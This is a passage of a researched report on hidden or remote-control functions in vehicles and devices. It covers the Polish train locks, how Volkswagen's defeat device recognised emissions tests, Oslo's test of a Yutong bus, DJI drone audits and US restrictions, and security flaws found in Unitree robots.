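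The dispute matters to anyone who wants to examine a machine they have bought. In the Top System case (C-13/20), the EU's Court of Justice held that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program (turn it back into readable code) to correct errors, including by switching off a harmful function. Newag argues in its suit that the researchers corrected no error, because they changed only a stored value and installed no modified software. This argument weakens its earlier suggestion that they had altered the trains' software. Woźniak replies that nobody could have known which value to change without understanding the program. Newag also argues that neither SPS nor the operator lawfully held the software, since neither had bought a licence. If the courts accept that, a train's owner could have no right to examine its software to find out why it stopped.

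### How Volkswagen's engines recognised a test

Diesel engines produce soot and nitrogen oxides, and reducing one tends to increase the other. Sending some exhaust back into the engine lowers nitrogen oxides but creates more soot, which builds up in the particulate filter. The state of New York alleged that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, though it was required to last 120,000. Running the engine cleanly all the time would have worn the filter out sooner.

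Regulators test emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. The driver follows a published speed profile. The main US test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Because the profile is public, any laboratory can repeat the test, but a manufacturer also knows exactly what to program the engine computer to look for.

*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) explained how the defeat device in Volkswagen's software worked. "Defeat device" is the legal term for something that weakens emission controls in normal driving without a permitted reason. The central part of Volkswagen's was a variable that the documentation called the "acoustic condition", a name that suggests a connection to engine noise.

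When the driver started the engine, the computer checked four temperature and air-pressure readings. The permitted ranges were so wide that the engine almost always started in its clean mode. The software then compared the time and distance driven with up to seven pairs of curves, each giving the shortest and longest distance a car could have covered by that moment in a particular test. A car on a motorway soon exceeded the limits for a city test, and one in a traffic jam fell below them. Once the car was outside every pair of curves, the computer switched to its normal mode, changing the fuel injection and, in many versions, the amount of exhaust sent back into the engine.

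Volkswagen's cars started in clean mode, which made the software unlikely to misclassify a test as an ordinary trip, an error that could have exposed the company. If it misclassified an ordinary trip as a test, the car ran cleanly for longer, which did Volkswagen no harm. General Motors had used a cruder method in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Official tests then took place with the air conditioning off, and the cars used a more polluting fuel mixture whenever it was on. The company paid an $11 million fine.

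### West Virginia University's road tests

The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired a team at West Virginia University to measure how much US diesel cars polluted on real roads. The team was not looking for fraud. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how they put portable instruments into three cars and drove them on five routes in California, through cities, along highways and up and down hills.

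On the road, one car exceeded the US limit for nitrogen oxides by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. The third mostly stayed within the limit, except on the hilly route. In the standard test at the California regulator's laboratory, the first two cars emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre, about half the limit and a little over a third of it. Starting conditions could not explain the higher emissions on the road, because the road tests had used warm engines, which normally pollute less than cold ones.

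The report called the cars A, B and C and confined its conclusions to them. Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team, later listed the two dirty cars as a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat and the third as a BMW X5. The team had a project award of about $69,000 and took what cars it could find at two rental agencies and from a private owner around Los Angeles, so the choice owed a lot to chance. Carder told WVU Magazine's *Double Exposure* (2016) that the outcome might have been different if suitable cars had been available on the East Coast.

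California's regulator pursued the discrepancy. On 18 September 2015, sixteen months after the university's report, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally accused Volkswagen of evading its tests. Four days later the company admitted that 11 million of its diesel vehicles worldwide used the software, Scientific American reported.

Higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory do not alone prove that a maker has hidden anything. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road, and about 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, according to the University of Michigan. The makers said that legal exemptions covered their devices. Investigators could measure the excess emissions, but to find the cause they needed access to the software or an admission from the company.

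### What 926 versions of the firmware contained

Contag and colleagues obtained that access without the maker's help. They downloaded firmware, the software stored in the engine computer, from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops and from car enthusiasts who modify their engines. The enthusiasts also traded the computer's technical documentation, which described the acoustic condition in block diagrams. The researchers could not be certain these documents were authentic, but they checked the important parts against the code.

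They then wrote a program called CurveDiff to search for the same behaviour automatically. It looked for places where the firmware read two curves at the same point in time and checked whether the distance driven lay between them. It then compared the curves with known emissions tests. Among 926 versions of the firmware, CurveDiff found 406 potential defeat devices, spanning eight years. They are only potential because a version can contain the check without using it. The result of the check could affect exhaust recirculation in at least 268 versions, and the researchers confirmed that it did in 247 of those.

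The device also became more elaborate over time. The documentation from 2005 and 2006 contained the acoustic condition but no test curves. Five pairs of curves appeared in May 2007, and there were seven by January 2009. In December 2014, when California was already investigating, new Passat firmware added a check of the steering-wheel angle. A car on a dynamometer doesn't need to be steered, so the check gave the software another way to detect a test. Those firmware versions also matched the largest number of official tests.

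Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch, the parts supplier that made the engine computer, had written the defeat device and that Volkswagen had activated and adjusted it through settings. They found another defeat device in a Bosch computer in the Fiat 500X. It used a timer to make the car clean its nitrogen oxide trap less often once 26 minutes and 40 seconds had passed since the engine started. Standard emissions tests last about that long. Fiat Chrysler had said in February 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test, which is arguably consistent with using a simple timer.

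### What certification missed and outsiders found

Both sets of software used ordinary readings, such as time, distance and position, to detect what was happening to the vehicle. Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly when the readings matched an official test, which was predictable enough for the software to recognise. The Impuls trains could pass an ordinary test run because inspectors would not normally leave a train at a competitor's workshop for ten days first, so the test did not trigger the hidden behaviour.

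Emissions regulators measured what came out of the exhaust and did not read the code. Certification of the trains' software failed in a different way. According to Woźniak, any new version must be fully recertified before a train may run with it on public tracks. Either certification missed the locks, or someone installed them without recertifying the software. The same rule then made the locks harder to remove. Dragon Sector changed only stored values, which left the certified program untouched. It did not repair train 31WE-015 because removing the date lock would have meant changing the program itself.

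Road measurement was cheap and needed no cooperation from Volkswagen, but it worked because pollution is easy to measure and the cars polluted on nearly every trip. Reverse engineering could explain the cause, but it took specialists months and required physical access to the trains or, in Volkswagen's case, leaked documents. AI tools can now speed up parts of this work. CurveDiff made it much faster to check further versions, but only for the kind of device researchers already understood, and it was not designed to find a timer like Fiat's.

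The public did not learn about Volkswagen's test curves for more than eight years, although they affected cars every day. The train locks were discovered because they stopped trains and cost a workshop money. A function meant for a future conflict might do nothing until then, so investigators would have to search a machine that appeared to work perfectly, with no breakdown to explain or excess pollution to measure. In ordinary code, unlike in a neural network, they could at least look for suspicious dates and coordinates.

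## The Oslo test of a Chinese electric bus

In August 2025, Ruter, the public transport authority for Oslo and neighbouring Akershus, examined an electric bus made by the Chinese company Yutong. The bus had no faults, but Ruter had more than 100 Yutong electric buses and wanted to know what the company could see and do through their mobile connection. Yutong is the world's largest maker of electric buses, and the Chinese government owns part of it, according to *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS. Ruter's results led Denmark, Britain and Singapore to look into their own Chinese buses.

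### Two buses inside a mountain

Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes a test of a brand new Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. The testers took both buses into a mountain, where the rock blocked outside signals and made it easier to isolate the buses' own communications. A photo caption in Newsday places the test in Sandvika, near Oslo, on 14 August. Ruter wanted to know whether the cameras could send pictures out of the bus and whether someone could affect the bus through its connection. It published the results at the end of October.

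The cameras had no internet connection, so Ruter saw no risk that the buses would transmit images or video. Disconnected cameras do not prevent a bus from sending other data, however. Remote diagnostics only work if a bus sends data on the condition of its parts, and Yutong confirms that it collects vehicle data for maintenance.

On the second question, Ruter found that Yutong had direct digital access to each bus for software updates and diagnostics. The connection ran over the mobile network through a Romanian SIM card and reached the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The Romanian card probably has an ordinary explanation. A SIM card from one EU country also works in the others and in Norway, so a manufacturer that sells across Europe can fit the same card in every bus.

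Experts also found vulnerabilities in a Chinese software update platform whose clients include Yutong. They reported the flaws to the provider, which has since fixed them. Ruter does not say what an intruder could have done with them. In the worst case, an outsider with no connection to China could have used them to reach vehicles of several brands.

### What the access could and could not do

In an electric vehicle, the battery management system typically controls heavy switches between the battery and the motors, and opens them if it detects a dangerous fault. Altered software could report a fault in a healthy battery, much as the Polish trains reported a compressor failure that had not happened. It could also leave the switches open the next time the driver tried to start the vehicle. Ruter has not said which method would work on the Yutong bus, or whether the bus could lose power while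 moving.

Ruter identified a way the maker could stop the bus. It did not report that Yutong had ever used it, or that the testers had stopped a bus this way themselves. Ruter also said that nobody could operate the buses remotely, according to the Associated Press' *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025). The headline says the buses "can be stopped remotely" but omits Ruter's qualification "in theory".

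Movia, the public transport company for Copenhagen and eastern Denmark, told the Associated Press that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. It based this on a conference presentation by advisers from the University of South-Eastern Norway. In a note dated 5 November 2025, Movia said remote driving was impossible because the cameras were offline. The lack of a camera feed would stop someone from steering the bus through traffic remotely, but not from cutting its power.

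The European Union's later risk assessment called the function undisclosed, but Ruter's statement does not. It describes access "for software updates and diagnostics", a normal feature of modern vehicles that Yutong openly acknowledges. On this evidence, it was not a hidden function like the workshop coordinates in the Polish trains. "Undisclosed" could still be accurate if Yutong never told its customers that the connection reached the power supply. Ruter has not said what Yutong told it before the sale.

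### Yutong's denial

Yutong told the newspaper Berliner Zeitung that remote control of its buses was "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The company said the T-Box, which handles mobile communication, was not physically connected to the steering, propulsion or brakes. It said remote updates needed the operator's explicit approval and covered only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions. Yutong also said it stored its EU vehicle data in encrypted form on Amazon servers in Frankfurt.

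Part of this denial is compatible with Ruter's findings, because Ruter never claimed that Yutong could steer or brake the bus remotely. The two accounts conflict over propulsion. Ruter says the connection reaches the control system for the battery and power supply, and an electric bus cannot drive without power. If Ruter is right, the lack of a cable between the T-Box and the motor makes little difference to whether the bus could be stopped remotely.

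Ruter's finding deserves more weight because Ruter examined the bus, while Yutong described its own design. But Ruter's public summary contains no wiring diagram or record of messages between the T-Box and the battery system, so outside engineers cannot check the disputed point. Yutong could have helped its case by publishing its own diagram.

The other assurances are more about what Yutong does than what it can do. The operator's approval protects a bus only if the bus itself blocks unapproved updates. If the approval is a step in Yutong's own procedure, the company could skip it. Storing the data in Frankfurt likewise doesn't determine who can read them.

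### What the Dutch bus could prove

The VDL bus could not receive software updates by radio, and Ruter called it "not that interesting" for that reason. The test shows that a bus with remote updates gives its maker access that a bus without them does not, which engineers could have predicted beforehand. It cannot show that Chinese buses are riskier than European ones, because the two buses differed in age, model and the presence of remote updates as well as in nationality.

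A better comparison would have been a new European bus with remote updates, such as the Mercedes eIntouro, which Sustainable Bus mentions. If the eIntouro's remote connection also reached the power supply, the technical finding would be the same for both makers, and the remaining difference would be which governments could put pressure on them. If it did not, Yutong's design would be open to criticism regardless of the company's nationality.

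Other Norwegian transport authorities discussed the test, known as "Lion Cage", in November 2025. Minutes published by Kollektivtrafikkforeningen (2026), the Norwegian public transport association, record a concern that the test gave the impression that only Chinese buses were affected. Members also asked whether they wanted over-the-air updates at all. The advisers whom Movia cited had similarly said that the problem affected all vehicles with such electronics.

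### The tractors disabled after a theft in Ukraine

Nobody has shown that a maker stopped a bus in this way, but someone did use remote access to disable farm machines during a war. In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken 27 farm machines, worth almost $5 million, from a dealership of the American manufacturer John Deere in occupied Melitopol, in southern Ukraine. The thieves moved some to Chechnya, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The dealership could follow the journey because the machines reported their positions by GPS. The thieves could not start the combine harvesters because someone had locked them remotely.

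CNN's source was an unnamed local businessman, and its report does not make clear whether the dealership or Deere sent the command. The source also said the thieves had found consultants in Russia to help them bypass the lock, and that they could still sell the machines for parts.

Few people outside Russia objected, since the lock worked against thieves. It had a legitimate purpose and needed no secret code. Still, the case is good evidence that a remote stop can work across a border, in wartime, on machines that an opponent physically holds. A function that disables a stolen harvester could also disable one that a farmer has paid for, if the people controlling it chose to. The case doesn't show whether Yutong would do this, but it weakens the view that such access is only a theoretical concern.

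### Isolating a bus and delaying its updates

Ruter kept its Yutong buses on the road. It found that their simple design made them fairly easy to protect. The systems inside the bus were only loosely integrated, and a single connection linked the critical functions to the outside world. Cutting that connection shuts out the manufacturer, and according to Bus-News, Ruter can do this by removing the SIM card.

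Removing the card is reliable, but someone has to visit each bus. It would therefore work better as a precaution when relations with China were deteriorating than as a response once buses had begun to stop. It also ends remote diagnostics and repairs, so known flaws remain until a mechanic installs the new software. Nor does it stop instructions already in the bus from running. The date lock in the Polish trains, for example, would have worked without any connection.

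A less drastic measure is to delay incoming signals. An update would first reach equipment under Ruter's control, which would hold it while staff found out what it was before passing it to the bus. Ruter said in its October statement that it was already introducing such mechanisms. If encryption prevents staff from reading the file, they can still see that an update has arrived and how large it is, and they could install it on one bus before releasing it to the others. This trial would reveal an update that disables a bus at once, but could miss one set to act on a later date. Even then, the delay prevents the maker from changing the whole fleet before anyone in Oslo notices.

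Ruter is also developing firewalls, which filter traffic according to set rules, to keep control of the buses local and protect them from hackers. A firewall might let diagnostic reports out while blocking commands to the power supply. Whoever writes the rules needs to know which messages the bus requires, and the maker knows this best. Ruter's stricter requirements for future purchases could help, because a buyer has much more leverage to demand documentation and local control before signing a contract than after delivery.

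These measures will become harder to apply. Ruter reports that today's buses have about the same functionality as a 2016 car, and its experts expect the risk to rise with driver assistance and automation. A bus that brakes for pedestrians needs a link between its cameras and its brakes. If the same computer also handles updates and navigation, no single cable separates the safe functions from the dangerous ones, and removing the SIM card may switch off services the driver needs. The reassuring result for the cameras may also not hold for the next generation of buses. Ruter calls the present a window of opportunity and wants national authorities to set requirements before it closes.

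### Denmark, Britain and Singapore

Movia had begun asking about Chinese buses before Ruter published anything. *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025), a briefing from Copenhagen's finance administration (Økonomiforvaltningen), includes the reply that Denmark's civil protection agency sent Movia on 3 September 2025. The agency knew of no case of anyone remotely disabling an electric bus, and of no specific threat from Chinese ones. It advised Movia to consider whether a compromised component shared by many buses could allow an attack on part or all of the fleet, regardless of manufacturer. It also suggested assessing whether the manufacturers were high-risk suppliers, and mentioned China's 2017 intelligence law as one factor.

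Movia relies on far more Chinese buses than the one Ruter tested. According to the same briefing, Yutong made 262 of the 613 electric buses that Movia needs on a weekday, and Chinese makers, including Yutong, made 420. Press reports, such as Sustainable Bus' *Denmark examines potential cybersecurity gap in Chinese-made electric buses, The Guardian reports*, gave a total of 469 Chinese-made buses. The difference of 49 equals the number of buses from Ebusco, which a rule based on the maker's headquarters would miss because the company is Dutch, although it has its buses assembled in China, mainly from Chinese components.

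Movia expects the Chinese share to reach 80% in summer 2027. It hires private operators, which choose the buses, and it cannot make them replace vehicles during a contract that may last 14 years. According to Økonomiforvaltningen, European buses would add 2.2% to 4.5% to the operators' costs. Several European makers have also delivered late.

In September 2026 Movia released an assessment by EY, the accountancy firm that had also audited the independence of Britain's Huawei centre. The assessment gave Movia no documented reason to single out Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*. Yutong's documents met all the criteria for software updates. But EY relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test a bus, so its assessment cannot show whether the connection reaches the power supply. Movia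 now wants clearer contract terms on remote access, updates and the reporting of security incidents.

Britain's inquiry took longer than some accounts suggest. RSIS reported that the inquiry ended on 3 January 2026 and confirmed that someone could disable the buses remotely. But when a member of the House of Lords put much the same claim to a minister a few days later, the minister replied that the department was "still looking at this", according to Westminster Brief. In late March the government was still withholding its findings until it had informed Parliament's Transport Committee, according to Parallel Parliament's *Buses* (2026).

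The transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, finally answered the committee on 22 May. She wrote that England has just over 600 Yutong buses and that mechanics update them in workshops, not remotely, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026). Officials considered these arrangements consistent with the government's security expectations, and Alexander also pointed to new UN-based rules on cybersecurity and software updates. Yutong and its British dealer, Pelican, had already said in November that updates required a visit to the vehicle, according to routeone's *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports* (2025).

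The British buses may well be safer than the one in Oslo if their equipment cannot accept remote updates, but the summary supports only the weaker claim that the agreed procedure does not use them. Alexander put Yutong's share at about 2% of all buses in England. Its share of the country's 5,000 electric buses, about 12%, is a better guide to future exposure because operators are replacing diesel.

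Singapore also relied at first on its suppliers' assurances. Its transport authority said in November 2025 that the country's twenty Yutong buses had no over-the-air capability. According to the Ministry of Transport's *Independent Testing to Verify Cybersecurity Capabilities of Electric Public Bus Manufacturer* (2026), the makers had given assurances during technical reviews, and the authority was carrying out further checks. Singapore has continued to buy from Yutong. EconoTimes reported that a consortium including the company won an order for 100 electric buses, due to enter service in stages from late 2026.

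### Norway's proposed limits

The Norwegian government is now considering the risks across the national bus fleet. In its *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026), the transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet) accepts that the weaknesses can affect all types of modern buses, electric or not, whatever their origin. It also considers it unlikely that Chinese actors would launch cyberattacks directly against Chinese vehicle brands. It nevertheless wants to limit buses from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation. The roads administration expects their share to reach about 60% by 2033 without new measures.

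The ministry's main concern is dependence on one dominant supplier. Norway would need buses to evacuate civilians and move soldiers in a war, and one successful attack on such a supplier could disable much of the fleet. The supplier could also do damage without touching the software, by withholding spare parts or service. Buying from several makers in several countries limits both dangers, even if no inspector ever learns what the code does. This argument is stronger than the Oslo test alone could support, and it would apply to some extent to a dominant European supplier too.

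The proposed guidance would advise counties to buy a substantial share of their buses from countries with which Norway cooperates on security, and to spread purchases among manufacturers. Counties could also depart from the zero-emission requirement for city buses when security required it. The ministry notes that a diesel bus from the same country would not solve the problem. Stortinget's *Innstilling fra transport- og kommunikasjonskomiteen om Representantforslag* records that nine members of parliament had proposed going further, by stopping purchases of Chinese buses and repealing the emission rule.

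The bus industry wants the state to be more specific. Responding to warnings from Norway's National Security Authority, Lunde (2025) asked whether the limit should be 20, 40 or 60% of a fleet, and whether it should apply to each contract, each county or the whole country. Lunde also wanted the counties compensated for more expensive buses. In its paper, the ministry leaves the percentage open and asks for views on it. The consultation closed on 19 November 2026, and Norway had not banned Chinese buses as of the start of the consultation's final weeks.

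In May 2026 the ministry told the roads administration to study which data buses send and receive, and whether the buses could run for long periods without a network connection. It also asked for physical tests if they would be useful, and for ways to protect the buses' propulsion systems from outside interference (Samferdselsdepartementet, *Supplerende tildelingsbrev nr. 10 oppdrag nr.18*, 2026). The results are due by 1 February 2027.

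## Chinese drones and walking robots: DJI and Unitree

Ruter tested one Yutong bus and published a summary. Drones from DJI and robots from Unitree, two Chinese companies, are much better documented than that bus, because researchers can buy one, take it apart and publish what they find without asking the maker. DJI is the world's largest drone maker, and *DJI drone IDs are not encrypted* (Bender, 2022) put its share of the world market for ready-made drones at roughly 70 to 80%. Unitree makes robot dogs and humanoid robots, and its G1 humanoid costs about $20,000. The United States has restricted new models from both companies. Researchers found an undocumented remote-access service in a Unitree robot dog. The public evidence against DJI is weaker, and much of it concerns a phone app and the drones' radio signals.

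### Audits of DJI's drones

An ordinary DJI drone has no mobile connection of its own. It exchanges radio signals with a controller, and DJI's app runs on the controller or an attached phone. Photos, video and flight logs reach the internet mainly through the app, so testers have to monitor the app as well as the drone.

DJI posts outside audits on its website. In 2018 it hired Kivu, a US investigations firm, which concluded that users controlled whether their photos, video and flight logs went to DJI. In a reply to Dutch journalists, DJI also cited a 2019 evaluation by the US Interior Department, a review by the consultancy FTI and one by Booz Allen Hamilton, which examined three models for the US drone company PrecisionHawk. Two of those three were Government Editions, which DJI made for agencies worried about data leaks, so their results are weak evidence about the drones sold in shops.

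DJI commissioned the most recent and most thorough audit from the US security firm OnDefend, which tested two current models, the Air 3S and the Matrice 4E, from October 2025 to March 2026. The testers examined the drones, their controllers and apps, the circuit boards, and radio signals from 1 megahertz to 6 gigahertz. OnDefend's *DJI Drone Security Evaluation* (2026) lists ten low-risk findings and thirteen observations, but nothing of medium risk or above. The testers found no hidden backdoors and saw no data leave the United States. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, called the audit the only outside chip-level assessment of DJI hardware.

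DJI (2026) described the assessment as its most comprehensive independent one to date. Its head of global policy, Adam Welsh, said technical evidence did not support the concerns behind the US restrictions, according to Digital Camera World. DJI also said firmware updates would deal with the low-risk findings.

OnDefend itself was more careful. According to sUAS News' *Independent assessment clears DJI drones of critical national security risks* (2026), it limited its conclusion to the test period and recommended continuous testing of firmware, updates and hardware across the whole range of devices. A penetration tester (someone who breaks into systems with the owner's permission) made a similar point in sUAS News' *Inside the DJI Trust Center* (2026), which compares what the audits state with how DJI presents them. The review begins with a disclaimer from OnDefend's guide to its tests.

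The finding about the United States is also limited, because a tester can see which server first receives the data, but not whether someone later copies it to another country or, as with Yutong's servers in Frankfurt, who can read it on the server. The audit is good evidence that these two models, running that winter's software, did not send data directly to China.

### The phone app and the drones' radio signals

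Studies that DJI did not pay for have been less favourable. In July 2020 the French security firm Synacktiv published an analysis of DJI GO 4, an Android app for flying DJI's drones. Synacktiv had done the work for an unnamed defence and public-safety technology vendor, and the US firm GRIMM confirmed the main results. The app could download and install its own updates without going through Google's app store, so DJI could put code that Google had not checked on a customer's phone. Earlier versions had also collected phone identifiers that a drone app does not need. DJI replied that the update function stopped people from flying with hacked versions of the app that removed height limits and no-fly zones.

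This resembles the Oslo finding. The researchers showed that DJI had a channel it could use to deliver harmful software, and DJI gave an ordinary reason for having it. The researchers did not show that DJI had used it against anyone.

Bender studied "drone ID", a signal that DJI's drones broadcast so that the authorities can identify them in flight. DJI had said the signal was encrypted, but it wasn't. Bender built a receiver with two inexpensive radio devices and decoded the signals in real time. The flaw exposes pilots to anyone nearby with similar equipment, but it doesn't send anything to China. It does show that a buyer should not rely on a supplier's description of its own security, even on a point that outsiders can check.

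### From the Pentagon list to the FCC ban

The Commerce Department restricted exports of US technology to DJI in December 2020, and the Treasury restricted American investment in the company a year later. In October 2022 the Pentagon put DJI on its list of "Chinese military companies", according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Fan, 2026, *DJI wins key procedural victory in lawsuit over inclusion on Pentagon backlist*). The list concerns a company's ties to China's armed forces and government, not the security of its products. The listing bars the Defense Department from contracting with DJI and, from 2027, from buying its products through third parties (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026, *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*). DJI sued in October 2024.

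In December 2024 Congress went further with its defence act for 2025, which gave the government a year to review drones from DJI and from Autel, a smaller Chinese maker. Unless a national security agency cleared the two companies by 23 December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to add them to its Covered List. Inaction by the agencies would therefore have the same result as finding a danger. Devices that emit radio signals need the FCC's approval before anyone may sell them in the United States, and equipment on the Covered List cannot get it.

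On 22 December 2025, a day before the deadline, the FCC listed all foreign-made drones and their critical components. The two Chinese companies face somewhat wider limits than other foreign makers because the act also covers their other communications and video surveillance equipment.

The FCC said that a review had found foreign drones to be a risk, according to CBS News' *FCC banning new foreign-made drones, a move China calls "discriminatory"*, but Digital Camera World reported that the promised security review of DJI never took place. Both can be right, because a group of government agencies assessed foreign drones as a class, which is different from testing one company's products.

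The ban applies to new models. Owners may keep flying the drones they have, and shops may still import and sell models the FCC has already approved, according to The Epoch Times. The Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security can also exempt drones they consider safe. A large fleet therefore remains in use. DJI said in December 2025 that more than 80% of the 1,800-plus state and local police and emergency agencies with drone programmes used its technology.

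These drones may yet be restricted. Broadband Breakfast's *Sen. Scott Urges FCC to Revoke Chinese Drone Approvals* (2025) reported that in October 2025 the FCC announced a vote on an order to prohibit the import or sale of listed equipment it had already approved. DJI has since warned that an FCC proposal could restrict widely used commercial drones. A ban on selling older models would not make the drones already in police cars any safer, so an agency that worries about DJI's access has to control what the app may send and which updates it installs.

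### DJI's challenges in 2026

DJI challenged the listing at the FCC and in court. In its February petition to the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, DJI (2026) argued that the FCC had exceeded its legal authority, ignored required procedures and violated the Fifth Amendment, which guarantees due process. The FCC asked the court to dismiss the case as premature because one of its bureaus had made the decision and the full commission had not yet reviewed it.

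In April the Defense Department urged the FCC to reject DJI's petition, calling foreign-made drones an "unacceptable risk" (Broadband Breakfast's *Defense Department Urges FCC to Oppose DJI Petition Over Security Risks* (2026)). DroneXL reported that opponents had relied on controversies about DJI's drone ID system, its apps and its alleged data collection, and that Autel replied that evidence against one company could not justify restrictions on another. Autel's objection is fair against a case based on flaws in particular products, but it has less force against a case based on Chinese law, which applies to both companies.

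The lawsuit over the Pentagon list produced a ruling first. *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation* (McNabb, 2026) reports that the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit rejected three of DJI's four arguments on 14 August 2026. The court accepted that substantial evidence showed DJI receiving certain assistance from the Chinese government, but it sided with DJI on the fourth argument. In the public version of the Pentagon's report, the government had blacked out the whole explanation in the section on how DJI contributes to China's defence industry. The lower court had filled the gap with other information and the government lawyers' arguments, which the appeals court did not allow.

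The case went back to the lower court, which may now read the classified record. DJI remains on the list, and the Pentagon listed it again in June 2026, giving additional reasons. The ruling left the FCC's restrictions in place. DJI welcomed the decision and repeated that it is not a military company.

### Whether a public finding came before the ban

By December 2025, before the FCC acted, researchers had publicly shown that a DJI app could install code outside the normal channel and that the company's drones broadcast an unencrypted signal. These findings are much weaker than the ban might suggest, because neither shows that DJI passed customers' data to the Chinese state or disabled a drone.

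The government's published reasons concern possible harms. The FCC (2025) quoted a national security determination that foreign drones "could enable persistent surveillance, data exfiltration, and destructive operations". The same text mentions drones "disabled at will via software updates". Any manufacturer that can update its drones remotely has this capability.

There may be stronger evidence that the public has not seen. In 2024 members of Congress asked the government to declassify a laboratory's analysis of Chinese drones, writing that, as far as they understood, the analysis revealed no sensitive sources or methods (sUAS News' *Request to Declassify Information on National Security Risks of Chinese-Made Drones* (2024)). In 2026 a senator cited classified findings to defend the restrictions on DJI and Autel, according to DRONELIFE (2026). Classified evidence can be sound, but outside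 engineers cannot check it and DJI cannot respond to it.

The OnDefend audit does not settle the question either. DJI released it on 28 May 2026, five months after the ban and about two weeks after the FCC's deadline for replies on DJI's petition. A clean audit hardly affects a case for the ban based on future updates and Chinese law. But if the case is based on what DJI's drones do now, the government should be able to publish at least one test that shows it.

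### The remote-access service in the Go1

The evidence about Unitree is more specific. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, two independent security researchers, examined the Go1, a robot dog that Unitree released in 2021. They found that CloudSail, a program from another Chinese company, started whenever the robot was switched on. CloudSail creates a tunnel, a direct connection through the internet that works even when the robot is behind a home or office firewall.

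Anyone with the right management key could use the tunnel to take complete control of a connected Go1, watch through its camera and get into the owner's network through it, according to *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), a security notice from AHA!, a Texas hackers' association. AHA! wrote that no documentation supplied with the robot mentioned the service, and classed it as "hidden functionality".

The researchers had told Unitree of their suspicion on Twitter in December 2023. They published details on 21 March 2025, and the key stopped working within days. heise online's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover* criticised the company for reacting more than a year late. The program stayed on the robots after the key was withdrawn. AHA! advised owners to disable the program themselves, because the maker could always issue a new key.

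In a statement published in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, Unitree called the problem a vulnerability and denied that it was a backdoor. It said the tunnel let customers control the robot remotely, and that hackers had illegally obtained a key managed by the tunnel provider. According to the company, the Go1 was offline unless its owner connected it, very few were online, and it had stopped making the robot about two years earlier. Unitree said it changed the key on 24 March and closed the tunnel service on 29 March, and that its later robots had never used the service.

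Most of this is compatible with what the researchers reported. A program can start when the robot does and still reach nobody until the owner connects the robot to the internet. The main disagreement is about disclosure. Unitree pointed to a service agreement on the tunnel's website that mentioned risks to stability and security, but an owner who didn't know the tunnel existed had no reason to look for that agreement.

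### Flaws that let strangers take over a robot

In September 2025 Makris and Finisterre published a second flaw, in models that Unitree was still selling. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reported that it affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. Owners use Bluetooth to send a new robot their Wi-Fi details. The robots did not properly check who was sending these details or what they contained, and every robot relied on the same built-in secret. A stranger within Bluetooth range could therefore take full control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby without further help from the attacker.

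The researchers had contacted Unitree in May. They said they published because the company stopped answering in July. On 29 September Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Makris was particularly concerned about police in Nottinghamshire, England, who had begun testing a Go2 and, he said, had ignored his warnings.

In February 2026, researchers disclosed another weakness, in how Unitree packages its firmware, that seemed to affect everything the company then sold. The weakness did not by itself let attackers plant false updates. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, said that nobody had publicly documented a way to do so without the owner's knowledge.

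In August the researcher Olivier Laflamme showed two more ways to gain full control of a G1, one of them starting over Bluetooth. Unitree's servers would unlock a robot's secret key for any registered customer without checking whether that customer owned the robot. Laflamme tried the attack on two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far it would spread in a warehouse. This time Unitree cooperated, fixing the server check within about two months and paying Laflamme $5,000, according to Paganini (2026) in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*. The faults inside the robot take longer to repair. At the end of August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm any firmware version that fixed them.

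### What the G1 sent, and where

The Spanish company Alias Robotics studied what a G1 sends in normal operation. The robot encrypts its internet traffic, so an observer on the network sees only the destination, the timing and the amount of data. To read the contents, the researchers used a probe inside the robot to copy each message just before encryption. They recorded ten minutes of traffic on 9 September 2025.

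In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) reports that the G1 was set to send status messages of about 4.5 kilobytes every 300 seconds. They contained the battery's charge and temperature, the joints' positions and temperatures, the robot's orientation, the programs it was running and its memory use. The robot connected to two servers within seconds of starting and reconnected if the link failed. Mayoral-Vilches found no request for consent, no privacy notice and no way to opt out. On this evidence, the G1 sent data that its owner had not agreed to share, which is a fairly mild form of data exfiltration.

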